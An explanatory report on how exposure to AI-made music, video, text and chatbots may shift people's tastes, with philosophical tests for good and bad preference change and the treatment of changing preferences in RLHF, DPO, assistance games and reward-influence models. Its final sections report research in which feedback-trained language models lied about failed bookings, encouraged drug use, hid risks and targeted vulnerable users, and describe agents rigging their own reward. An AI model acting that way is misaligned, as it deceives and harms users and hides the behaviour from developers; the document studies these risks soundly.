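AI-generated music makes up a much larger share of uploads than of listening. In April 2026, it accounted for 44% of new uploads to Deezer, or about 75,000 tracks a day, according to Smithsonian Magazine. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that this had risen to nearly 90,000 tracks a day by October. But AI tracks draw only 1 to 3% of streams, and if fraud still accounts for up to 85% of those, plays by real listeners could be as little as 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams.

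Apple Music's figures are similar, although the service has different rules. An Apple Music executive said in April that more than a third of the tracks it receives are entirely AI-made but that they get less than 0.5% of listening, according to AppleInsider. Fraud could inflate this share too. Apple says manipulated streams are below 0.5% of the total, according to 9to5Mac, which is the same upper limit as for AI music.

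If AI songs make up 0.5% of what she plays, someone who plays 50 songs a day hears one AI song every four days. She would need about nine months to hear 69 of them, and in that time she would hear more than 13,000 songs by people. In the worked example, her taste would settle half a percent of the way towards AI music, even without any pull back.

Averages can hide heavy listeners, however. Many people who join Deezer from other services bring AI tracks with them, but Deezer's figures don't show how often they played them. Wendel reports that 32% of people in the Deezer-Ipsos survey said they had never listened to fully AI-generated music, down seven points in a year, although many people would not know whether they had. Exposure also depends on company policy. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) reports that Apple is introducing a "Made With AI" label and that Spotify has said it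 will keep AI artists out of its recommendations. A service that recommended AI artists could expose its users to far more AI music than these averages suggest.

The available figures for video mostly describe what YouTube offers. In late 2025, the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new account and recorded the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, that it was shown. The Decoder reports that 21% were AI-generated, though none of the first 16 were. One new account is a small sample, and an established user's feed may look different. Kapwing also found that 278 of 15,000 popular channels posted only AI "slop" and together had more than 63 billion views, according to RTTNews. These videos have an audience, but we can't calculate their share of viewing without YouTube's total views.

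AI-written text is harder to avoid. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million web pages and corrected for the errors of AI detectors. It estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

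Those figures cover all the pages a web crawler could reach, old and new. The AI share is higher among newly published articles. Attard (2026) cites a report by the search-marketing firm Graphite titled *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. According to Visokay and colleagues, Graphite found that the share among new English-language articles then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. The share across all pages can still rise, because new pages with a high AI share keep joining older ones with almost none.

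A web page may have hardly any readers. AI text was most common on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, where 27.5% of pages contained it. The share was 11.6% on the most connected sites, which include Yahoo, Harvard and the *Financial Times*. If people do most of their reading on well-connected sites, the lower figure better reflects what they read, though links are only a rough proxy for visits. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit that detected AI use in about 9% of US newspaper articles from summer 2025, mostly in small local papers.

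Chatbots probably expose people to more AI writing than the web does, because every answer is AI-made and the user has asked to read it. In Deezer's survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 25% said they used AI every day, up seven percentage points in a year, and 49% used it at least weekly. Some of that use may involve pictures or other tasks, but many people still read AI writing daily, while the average listener hears an AI song a few times a month at most. If AI is already changing what people like, the change is more likely to appear in their taste in prose than in their taste in music.

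### Rough timescales

How fast a preference shifts depends heavily on what kind it is. A single song or vegetable can gain or lose appeal within days, but developing a taste for a style requires liking to carry over from one item to the next, which often doesn't happen. The closest thing to a measurement for a style is the eight-month estimate from the chatbot trial, which relies on an assumed gap and on a rise in ratings that may have had other causes.

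Habits can outlast the conditions that produced them, as in the phone-use trial. But the salt-reduction programme that Maruya and colleagues tested had no lasting effect on how much salt people ate.

The confidence ratings in the table are judgements about the timescale, not about how large the change would be or whether it would be good for the person.

| Type of preference | Rough timescale | Evidence | Confidence |
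|---|---|---|---|
| Single item, such as a song or vegetable | Days to weeks, over roughly 5 to 15 exposures; liking may then fall | Laboratory experiments, feeding trials and Deezer's listening records | Moderate for things people find neutral at first, low for things they dislike |
| Style, such as AI music or a chatbot's manner | Probably months or longer | Small changes over four weeks with chatbots; weak carryover between vegetables | Low, since no trial has tested it directly |
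| Sensory set point: salt | One to three months | Several low-sodium diet trials, though not all found a shift | Moderate |
| Sensory set point: sweetness | No shift within six months | The Sweet Tooth Trial and earlier trials in adults | Moderate, because the diets in the largest trial differed less than planned |
| Habit | Weeks to fade for phone use; decades for some grocery brands | A randomised trial with payments; purchase records of US migrants | Moderate for phones, low for brands |
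| Political view on one issue | Minutes after an open argument, with partial fading over weeks; about seven weeks for a small shift from a feed | Persuasion trials with chatbots; the experiment on X | Moderate for a small shift, low for how long it lasts |
| Party loyalty | No measurable shift within seven weeks to three months | Feed experiments on X, Facebook and Instagram | Moderate over months, low over years |

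## Whether exposure changes values or only experience and skill

Measuring how fast a person's ratings change doesn't show what has changed in the person. A listener who rates AI songs higher in December than in January may have learned to hear more in them, discovered a taste she already had, or begun to care about something new. Her ratings could be the same in each case, but whether the service has done her any good depends on which one happened.

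Liking something is also different from valuing it. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) adopts four conditions for valuing from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. People who value opera believe that it is good, respond to it emotionally, see it as giving them reasons to act, and feel that these reactions are justified. So if a listener enjoys AI songs but wishes she didn't, she likes them without valuing them.

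### Stable tastes and growing skill

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argue that a rise in liking need not involve any change of taste. An older economist, Alfred Marshall, had observed that people who hear more good music tend to develop a stronger taste for it. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977), they reply that calling this a change of taste explains nothing. In their theory, what people want is music appreciation, which they produce for themselves out of listening time and "consumption capital", the skill and knowledge they have built up by listening before:

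appreciation now = M(listening time, music capital)

music capital now = h(past appreciation, education)

How much a person wants appreciation, compared with everything else, stays fixed, but the amount an hour produces changes. Suppose an hour of string quartets gives a listener 2 units of appreciation when she is a beginner and 6 units a year later. Each unit now takes her 10 minutes instead of 30, so she consumes more of it, just as she would buy more of a good whose price fell. She may not spend more time listening, though. Two hours a week used to give her 4 units and now give her 12, so her hours will rise only if she wants more than 12.

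Stigler and Becker call this beneficial addiction. In harmful addiction, use reduces the capital. Each dose of heroin makes later euphoria harder to produce, so a user who won't accept much less euphoria takes more heroin and still gets less euphoria than before. "Harmful" here means only that the capital shrinks, not that using the drug is unwise.

The theory fits learning to love difficult music very well. A practised listener notices when a theme returns in a different key, in music that a beginner hears only as noise. The theory also fits the portrait experiment, in which people came to like difficult pictures by evaluating them and not just by seeing them. It fits Zajonc's nonsense words less well, because they offered little to become skilled at.

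The usual objection is that the theory can explain anything. If someone liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year, most people would say her taste has changed. According to Mises Daily, an economics site, Stigler and Becker rule out such changes by definition, renaming them changes in consumption capital. Her capital must have grown if she comes to like something more, and shrunk if she tires of it.

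The objection is partly fair. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by how useful it is. But they draw some testable predictions from it. Young people should invest more in music than old people, because they have more years left to enjoy the results. A price rise should reduce use a lot if an addiction is beneficial and only a little if it is harmful.

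Researchers could also measure skill separately, for instance by testing whether listeners recognise a returning theme or can tell two performances apart. Skill would be a more likely explanation if liking rose more with test scores than with the number of plays, or if a lesson about the style raised liking without extra listening. It would be an unlikely explanation if liking rose and the scores didn't.

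Even if tastes are stable in this sense, that is not very reassuring. Stigler and Becker extend the theory to advertising, which they think works by making people believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that a product gives them more of what they already want. Someone who believes a false advertisement therefore has the same tastes as before. By the same reasoning, a person who comes to depend on a flattering chatbot always wanted to feel competent and has only found an easier way to feel that way.

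### Discovered preferences

Exposure may instead teach people what they liked all along. The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Becoming a Vampire* (2014) uses the example of durian, a pungent fruit from Southeast Asia that some people find disgusting and others call the king of fruits. Someone who has never eaten durian can't choose between it and pineapple for breakfast by asking herself which taste she prefers, and other people's descriptions won't settle the question. One bite would settle it, but it seems odd to say that the bite changed her taste, since she has only learned how durian tastes to her.

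Paul doubts that she had a preference about the taste before the bite. On the discovery reading, she did have one, because her palate was already such that she would like durian, and that is enough to count as a preference.

If exposure mainly reveals preferences people already have, it should make some people like a thing more and others like it less, because some will discover that they hate it. Yet in Zajonc's experiment, each of the twelve nonsense words got higher ratings from the people who saw it more often. Discovering existing preferences could produce this pattern only if people start out too pessimistic about new things. They sometimes do. For example, listeners who expected to dislike AI songs then rated them as highly as human ones.

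A better test would vary the order of exposure. Researchers could have one group listen to style A for three months and then style B for three months, while another group does the reverse. If listening only reveals what people like, both groups should end with about the same average ranking once they know both styles well and have had a break from them. A lasting difference between the groups would mean that exposure had helped create the preference.

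### Constructed preferences

People may not have a finished preference to discover. Kanwal and Tran draw on a tradition in decision research, associated with Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, which holds that people often form a preference only when asked for it. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two figures give the same information. Someone whose answer depends on the wording has no settled ranking of the options.

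Choosing can also change what a person prefers. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak. Giving an unfamiliar song a thumbs-up may therefore strengthen the listener's liking for it as well as record it.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people build preferences out of their reasons and values. Those reasons and values can be quite stable. If a listener who cares about craftsmanship learns that a songwriter spent weeks refining an AI-assisted track, she may start to prefer it without any change in her values.

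A service could measure how much asking for ratings affects preferences by playing the same songs to two groups, asking one for ratings every week and the other only at the end. If the first group's preferences changed more, giving ratings would have helped to change them. The effect should be largest for things people barely care about, like the choice between the words "mug" and "cup".

Some behavioural economists deny that people have true preferences, holding that when someone's preferences conflict, nothing makes one truer than the others. Justice Everywhere's *What I Really, Really Want* defends true preferences against this view. The view seems too strong for things people care about deeply, since a committed vegetarian will turn down a steak however the waiter describes it. But where people have no true preference, a company can't defend its recommendations by claiming that they helped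 users find out what they really wanted.

### Sour grapes and character planning

On the interpretations so far, a person's values stay the same. But sometimes people come to want different things, and for bad reasons. In the fable that gave Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) its title, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster, a philosopher, calls this adaptive preference formation. If the only goal is to give everyone what they want, keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm, because he no longer wants them. Elster objects that the fox stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

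Suppose the music service moves human singers to a more expensive plan that the listener can't afford, and she gradually decides they were overrated. Her satisfaction scores recover, and by her present preferences she has lost nothing.

People can also adjust to their limits on purpose, which Elster calls character planning and considers healthy. A migrant who can't afford rice may set out to enjoy wheat, knowing why. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three ways of distinguishing character planning from sour grapes in Elster's work and rejects them all. Elster describes sour grapes as a purely causal process, but deliberate decisions have causes too. He also says it happens behind the person's back, but so does getting hungry, which is harmless. Finally, he says character planning follows a person's higher-order preferences, meaning preferences about what to prefer.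 Colburn answers with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who was brought up to want to be obedient and so suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. Her higher-order preference may itself be a case of sour grapes.

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, looks at the result instead and argues that only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. The fox presumably still likes ripe grapes in general and thinks less only of the bunch he can't reach. If the listener's preferences have changed in the same way, she should still rate human singers highly when she doesn't know that they are on the expensive plan. If she planned the change, she should be able to say that she taught herself to enjoy what she could afford.

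### Aspiring to a new value

Callard uses the term "aspiration" for trying to acquire a value one doesn't yet have. Bill, for example, has never cared for classical music, but he takes a class, listens to a piece every night and buys a season ticket for the symphony. He doesn't expect this to reduce his stress or impress anyone. He could say he is doing it because music is valuable in itself, but he can't yet appreciate that value. Callard contrasts aspiration with self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to serve values they already hold. Callard gave up vegetarianism, for instance, to be a good guest when visiting relatives in Hungary.

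Both differ from merely being changed. For Callard, a change is a person's own work if she makes it because of what she sees as reasons for it. Someone who stops eating meat because the shops have run out has changed, but the change is not her own work. By this standard Bill is changing himself, while the listener whose mix slowly filled with AI songs has mostly had the change happen to her.

Callard thinks that aspiration needs "proleptic" reasons, which combine something that appeals to a person now with a value she has only begun to grasp (Katsafanas, 2019, *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*). In one example, a student wants to appreciate music but still has to bribe herself with chocolate to sit through a symphony. She can't yet listen purely out of love for music, but she isn't listening just for a grade either, since she would reject a shortcut that earned the grade without the appreciation.

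Katsafanas agrees that people do this but sees no need for a new kind of reason. He once hated running but ran anyway, because he liked being outdoors and clearing his head. As running became easier and he noticed more to enjoy, he came to love it for its own sake. Ordinary reasons were enough at every stage, though they changed along the way. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* adds that Callard's learners seem oddly joyless, in that they respect their pursuits but have no desire to engage in them.

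Whichever account is right, aspiration should be visible in what people do. Bill looks for harder pieces, asks for help and puts up with evenings he doesn't enjoy. If he had only let a playlist run and ended up liking what it played, habituation or mere exposure would explain the change better.

### Choices that change the chooser

Bill can stop at any time, but some choices are hard to judge beforehand because they change people so much. Paul imagines someone who has one chance to become a vampire. All her friends have become vampires and say life has never been better. She can't know what being a vampire is like until she becomes one, and her friends' enthusiasm is poor evidence because they now have the preferences of vampires. Paul thinks having a first child has the same structure, and suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover who they will become.

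Considering people's higher-order preferences, or what they want to want, doesn't always help. *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (2021) points out that parents often come to prefer having had the particular child they had, and that people's higher-order preferences can also differ before and after such an experience. Years of daily conversation with an AI companion might change people in this way, though a single song would not, but the trials so far have lasted only weeks.

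### Approval by the later self

Two cases can help test ways of telling a good change from a bad one. In the first, Bill spends a year on his project and comes to love difficult music. In the second, a writer starts showing her drafts to a chatbot that praises everything. In January she finds the compliments cloying and wants honest criticism. By December she prefers the chatbot to the blunt friend who used to read her work.

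The simplest test is whether the person is glad afterwards. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein similarly proposed that nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option, should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Bill is glad that he learned to love quartets, so his change passes. But the writer's change passes too, because she is also glad. She thinks her drafts have improved and that her friend was always too harsh.

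People may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values, a problem that Paul and Sunstein raised and Pettigrew (2022) discusses in *Nudging for changing selves*. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, accepts that the test works best when a nudge helps people do what they already wanted or helps them with self-control. It works less well when people would be content with the results of either of two nudges. If a friend had taken Bill to jazz clubs instead, he might now be just as glad to have learned to love jazz. Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test gives no unique answer for life-changing decisions.

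Regret is more informative than approval, because if the writer came to wish she had never used the chatbot, she would be judging it harshly even with the preferences it had given her.

### Approval by the earlier self

The test of asking the person beforehand gives the right answer about the writer. In January she would have been dismayed to learn that she would avoid criticism by December, so the change fails the test.

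The test works less well for Bill. Before he started, he might have said that he had better things to do with his evenings than learn to enjoy string quartets. If his earlier preferences could rule out the change, he could never acquire a taste that he didn't already see the point of. The same rule would make a toddler's first dislike of artichokes final.

We could require only that the earlier self approve the attempt, not the result. Bill would pass, because he signed up for the class. But the writer might pass too, because in January she could have agreed to "a bit of encouragement" without foreseeing where it would lead.

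The earlier self may also have no settled view. *Nudges and incomplete preferences* (Oxford Uehiro Centre, 2022) considers people who are torn between careers and have not decided how to weigh their values. Nudging such a person towards law can violate what the article calls formative autonomy, because she may drift into law without ever working out what kind of person to be. A test that checks only for conflict with her earlier preferences would miss this problem, because those preferences did not rule law out.

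### Mill's experienced judges

John Stuart Mill looked to other people's judgment for the answer. Gibbs (1986) explains in *Higher and Lower Pleasures* that Mill thought only competent people who had experienced both of two pleasures could judge between them. In Mill's view, if all or almost all of these people decidedly prefer one, it is the more valuable.

Bill's change may pass this test if people who know both quartets and pop songs prefer the quartets. But people who tried quartets for a month and disliked them probably gave up before they learned enough to qualify as judges, so the judges are mostly people who came to like quartets. Many of them also still love pop songs and may see no need to rank the two.

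The writer's case is awkward for a different reason. Nearly everyone has experienced both praise and honest criticism, but just over half of the people who compared Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots preferred the sycophantic one. That is far from "almost all", so the test doesn't settle which is better, and it certainly doesn't count against flattery.

Mill replied that people often choose the nearer pleasure out of weakness, knowing it is worth less, and that those who abandon higher pleasures have lost the capacity for them. The writer may likewise have lost the ability to take criticism. But if we assume that every judge who prefers flattery is weak or incapable and disqualify her, the panel can only decide in favor of criticism. We would need separate evidence of the writer's capacity, such as whether she can still use a critical comment to improve a draft.

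### Openness of the process

Colburn's own proposal concerns how a preference came about. In his view, people are autonomous when they decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly, and covert influence prevents this. An influence is covert if it can explain the preference only while it stays hidden. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience leaves wanting some. They think they want it because ice cream is delicious. Anyone who learned about the frames would either find her own reasons for wanting it or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving.

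Bill passes easily, because he knows that he is training his ear. He may pick up some of the skill without noticing, but explaining this to him would not undo it. The writer probably fails, because her preference rests on the belief that the chatbot admires her work, and she might lose that preference if she found out that the chatbot praises everyone's.

But she could also shrug and say that she knows and likes it anyway. The influence is then no longer covert, but her writing may still be getting worse. Colburn treats the absence of covert influence as necessary for deciding independently and leaves open whether it is sufficient. The test can therefore rule out some changes, but passing it does not show that a change is good.

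A rule against covertly caused preference changes may also exclude harmless ones. If the misattribution account of mere exposure is right, even people's fondness for a tune they kept hearing in a shop would count as covertly caused, because it depends on their not knowing why the tune is easy to process. Researchers could test that account by telling half of the participants, before they rate each song, how often they have heard it.

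Perhaps Bill differs from the writer who knowingly chooses flattery because difficult music is worth loving and flattery is not. According to Rosen (2019), in *Matt Rosen ’20 reviews a recent book through a philosophical lens*, Callard holds that people can aspire only to what is good. Someone can work hard at becoming a gangster, but that is ambition rather than aspiration. The same rule would exclude the writer's new taste for flattery, however openly she acquired it. A company that adopted the rule would have to decide for its users which tastes are worth having, and Callard thinks it would be "both false and offensive" for a teacher to claim that kind of authority even over college students.

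## What changing preferences do to alignment methods

Philosophers have no agreed test for telling a good change of taste from a bad one, but developers still have to train AI systems on someone's ratings from a particular time. The common training methods settle which preferences to use by default, because each relies on a single reward function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much a person wants them. The formula doesn't account for when the person wanted them or how the system has affected the person since.

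### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, set out the standard equations. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b, for a prompt x:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

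Here r is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a large positive difference into one close to 100%. Developers then adjust the chatbot to maximise

average r(x, a) − τ × (distance from the original model)

The second term stops the chatbot from straying too far from the model it started as, and τ sets how strongly. Neither formula includes time, so an answer has the same reward whether people rated it in March or in November.

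Suppose 90% of raters preferred warm answers to plain ones last year, but only 30% do now. If a developer pools equal numbers of comparisons from both years, the best-fitting reward model gives the warm answer a 60% chance of being preferred. The developer will therefore train the chatbot to be warm, although most raters now want plain answers. Son and colleagues point out that a change like this looks like noise in the data, as if some raters had made mistakes.

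If tastes drift after training, the reward model goes out of date. *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that keeping the chatbot close to the original version limits how much it changes but does not correct the outdated reward.

Standard RLHF gives a chatbot little incentive to change its users' tastes, because the ratings come from paid annotators rather than users. But it can reward the chatbot for influencing the annotators. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, observe that annotators judge an answer after reading it, so flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out a fact can raise its score. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) adds that ratings collected right away favour answers that win immediate approval, even if following them would turn out badly.

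Annotators use chatbots too, which may also create a slower loop. If a year of using warm chatbots has led them to expect warmth, their next ratings will favour it, and the developer can't tell from those ratings that earlier chatbots influenced them.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves. There is still a reward, but it is implicit in how much more likely training has made each answer:

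r(x, a) = τ × log(new probability of a / original probability of a) + a term that depends only on x

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. DPO fits this reward with the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it averages old and new tastes just as RLHF does.

Son and colleagues propose giving older comparisons less weight. Their method multiplies a comparison's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each unit of time that has passed. If γ is 0.9 per month and last year's comparisons are twelve months older than this year's, each older one counts 0.28 times as much as a newer one. In the example, this lowers the warm answer's fitted chance of winning from 60% to 43%, so the plain answer becomes more likely to win.

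In their tests, this method clearly beat ordinary DPO when preferences changed and matched it when they didn't. But Son and colleagues had to simulate the changes, for instance by labelling some of the data with one reward model and the rest with another, so the tests don't measure how quickly real raters change their minds.

Discounting old data makes sense if people's tastes changed for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. If the chatbot changed them, it has affected the newest comparisons most, and giving those extra weight makes the next version follow that influence faster. This feedback loop takes several rounds of training. A single DPO run doesn't reward answers for changing people's tastes, because the developer has already collected all the comparisons.

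### Assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine pursue the same goal but only the person knows what it is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2016. The goal is a set of numbers, θ, that stays fixed throughout the game. The machine starts out uncertain about θ and narrows it down by watching what the person does. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask before it acts.

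The fixed-target assumption is that θ, which represents the person's preferences, does not change. Suppose a household robot has watched someone put sugar in her coffee on 200 mornings, and then she gives up sugar. If the robot treats all those mornings as evidence about one permanent θ, it will be very confident that she wants sugar and will mistake her first few refusals for errors.

The problem is worse if the machine can affect θ. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) had already studied agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. Its example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Succeeding in the career the child wants is worth 10 points to the child if that career is banking and 1 point if it is medicine.

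If the parents are certain to agree, asking either of them reveals a fact that the child can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning "uninfluenceable". But suppose the mother would say "banker", the father would say "doctor", and the child knows it. The child can then choose a goal by choosing whom to ask, which makes the learning "riggable". A child who wants the most points will ask the mother, even if asking her loses the child a point whatever the career, because that still leaves 9 points, compared with 1 for asking the father.

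An agent can also gain reward by avoiding a question. In a small simulation, an agent knew that both parents would say "doctor" if asked. It learned not to ask, stayed formally undecided between the two careers, and collected the banker's money. It earned 4.9 points by its own scoring, but only −0.1 when scored by the advice it had avoided.

An agent can still manipulate its reward even if it can't shift the outcome on average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent gets a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets the point if its side loses. The chance that the point is for a white win rather than a black win is 50% either way. But the agent will swap, because it is much easier to lose on purpose than to win.

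An assistance game with a fixed θ is uninfluenceable, since the person's goal is a fact for the machine to discover. If θ depends on what the machine does, the game can become riggable. Armstrong and colleagues suggest having the machine pursue the goal that people would have stated if nobody had switched it on. The machine can't tamper with that goal, but somebody has to work out what it would have been. They concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

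### Personalisation

A personalised system learns what each user wants instead of what the average rater wants, but it usually still treats each user's tastes as fixed. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) simulates a system that learns a user's tastes from feedback and compares it with one that knows their "true tastes" from the start. The learning system achieved 18% of the gain from knowing the true tastes after 5 rounds of feedback, and 65% after 40 rounds. If a user's tastes changed noticeably every few dozen rounds, the system would never catch up with them.

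*UPSHIFT* (2026) combines feedback from many interactions to check that it has found a "stable user preference". This is a sensible protection against noise, but a real change in preference could also look like noise.

A personal assistant might also hold back changes that its user would otherwise make. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this with two quantities, the user's values V and the assistant's picture of them, M. At each step, the assistant updates its picture:

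new M = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V

The user's values also move. The assistant pulls them towards its picture of her, and her own experience pulls them towards E, the values that suit her present circumstances:

new V = V + α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

The full model adds the influence of friends and some random exploration. Suppose V and M both start at 0 and the user's circumstances change, so that E is now 1. For illustration, let w be 0.1 and α be 0.3. Without the assistant, she gets halfway to her new values in 7 steps. With an assistant that updates slowly (λ = 0.05), she takes about 40. If the assistant never updates, she never gets more than a quarter of the way.

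Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in. The user may not notice it, because in their model people use the assistant more when its picture of them is accurate, even if both are poorly matched to the world. But the result depends on α, whose value they assumed and did not measure. An assistant that goes along with someone's old values may not influence her values at all.

The opposite risk is that a personalised system gives its users new preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but concedes that such systems might gradually shift people's preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. It calls this "preference laundering", since the system would appear to serve wishes that it had helped to create.

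### A model in which the reward can change

Carroll and colleagues provided a formal language for these problems with the Dynamic Reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes a system that repeatedly observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward. A DR-MDP also keeps track of the person who judges the results. It has five parts:

- S, the states the world can be in.
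- Θ, the cognitive states the person can be in, including preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A, the actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a changes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward for that step, as the person would judge it in cognitive state θ.

Because θ appears in T, actions can change what the person wants. Because it also appears in R, the same action can earn different rewards before and after the change. Developers therefore have to decide whose judgement counts at each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, three of which resemble common practice:

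- Real-time reward adds up each step as the person judges it at the time. Recommendation systems that maximise long-run engagement do roughly this.
- Initial reward judges every step by the person's starting preferences. A developer does this by learning a reward model once and then training a chatbot on long simulated conversations with it.
- Final reward judges every step by the preferences the person ends up with. RLHF resembles this, because annotators rate an answer after it has had its effect on them.

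These matches are loose. If we count a whole answer as one step, instead of each word or word fragment, RLHF looks more like a system that considers only the next step.

### Why changing the user can pay

Suppose a music service can play style A or style B for a listener. She gives A 0.6 points a step and B only 0.2, but after three steps of B her taste changes, and she gives B 0.9 from then on. The service adds up the points as she awards them, so it uses real-time reward.

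| Steps the service plans for | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 18.0 | 24.9 |

The two plans score the same over seven steps. Over any longer period, the service scores more by changing her taste, because the points it gains later outweigh the 1.2 points it gives up over the first three steps.

Whether B is the better plan depends on which of her tastes we use to judge it. Over ten steps, B scores 6.9 points by the taste she has at each step. It scores 2.0 by her starting taste, since she would have given every step 0.2, and 9.0 by her final taste. Plan A scores 6.0 on all three measures because her taste doesn't change under that plan.

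Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible tastes, nothing happens by chance, and any change of taste is permanent. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, every optimal plan changes the person's taste, provided the system plans far enough ahead. In the example, the best average is 0.9 after the change and 0.6 without it, and planning eight steps ahead is enough.

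Real tastes are less predictable, which weakens the incentive. Suppose that three steps of B change the listener's taste only with probability q, and that the service goes back to A if the taste doesn't change. Over ten steps, trying B is worth 4.8 + 2.1q on average, which is better than A only if q is above 57%. The service also has to learn that B is worth trying, which it can't do if its training never includes enough steps of B in a row.

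The sums also assume that 0.9 from the new taste is worth more than 0.6 from the old one, but the listener may just be giving higher ratings than before. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a person always prefers the system to leave them alone. Before the system influences them, they give 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. Afterwards they give 25 and 20. Over ten steps, leaving them alone gives a total of 50 points, whereas influencing them at every step but the last gives 185. Real-time reward is therefore higher when the system influences the person, even though they prefer to be left alone both before and after.

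Judging everything by the listener's starting taste would keep the music service on style A, but it would do so even if the listener came to love B through a friend. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. If the developer trains the chatbot on the user's initial preferences, it may keep encouraging those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

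### Drift without planning ahead

A service that plans only one step ahead would never play style B in the example, because 0.6 is more than 0.2. It can still change tastes through exposure alone. Suppose a listener's rating of A is π and her rating of B is 1 − π, and each song moves her taste 5% of the way toward that song's style. She starts almost indifferent, with π at 0.55. The service plays A because she rates it slightly higher. This raises π, so the service plays A again. After ten songs, she rates A at 0.73 and B at 0.27. After thirty, the ratings are 0.90 and 0.10.

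Another listener starts at 0.45, so the service plays her B, and after ten songs her ratings are the reverse of the first listener's. The difference between the two listeners has grown from 0.10 to 0.46. The service would have chosen the same songs if music had no effect on taste, so its objective gives it no incentive to influence taste. Boredom would slow or reverse the drift.

Carroll and colleagues would still count this as influence, because they define influence as any departure from how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. Their term "incentives for reward influence" can therefore cover side effects, which the narrower sense of "influence incentives" excludes.

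Even the narrower kind of incentive can remain when a system plans only one step ahead, because some influence is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less later. Only a system that plans further ahead would take that loss of trust into account, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon can also reward a system for building up a compulsive habit over weeks, so no single horizon avoids every kind of influence.

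A system can also end up planning ahead without its developers intending it. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by how much watch time it predicted for the whole session. Although the system chose one video at a time, its predictions depended on what the viewer would do next and what the system would show them later. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers repeatedly deploy such a system and retrain it on the new data, it will approach the best long-term strategy for watch time, provided its predictions are accurate enough. In practice the predictions contain errors and the audience keeps changing, so it isn't clear how close real systems get.

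### Language models trained on user feedback

Developers are increasingly interested in training chatbots on their users' ratings, which are free and may help with personalisation. This means the chatbot can affect the preferences of the same people who score it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model that its developers had already trained to be safe, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. After each round, the updated model talked to more users, whose ratings went into the next round.

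The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It began to encourage users to take drugs or steal when they wanted encouragement. When a booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded, or suggested that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another set of conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the researchers had programmed them to enjoy it if they did. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to try it and then rate the rest of the conversation highly.

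These results came from tests in which every user rewarded the bad behaviour. In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues also tested a population in which only 2% of users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and to encourage harmful behaviour only with them. A developer who looked at average behaviour could easily miss this.

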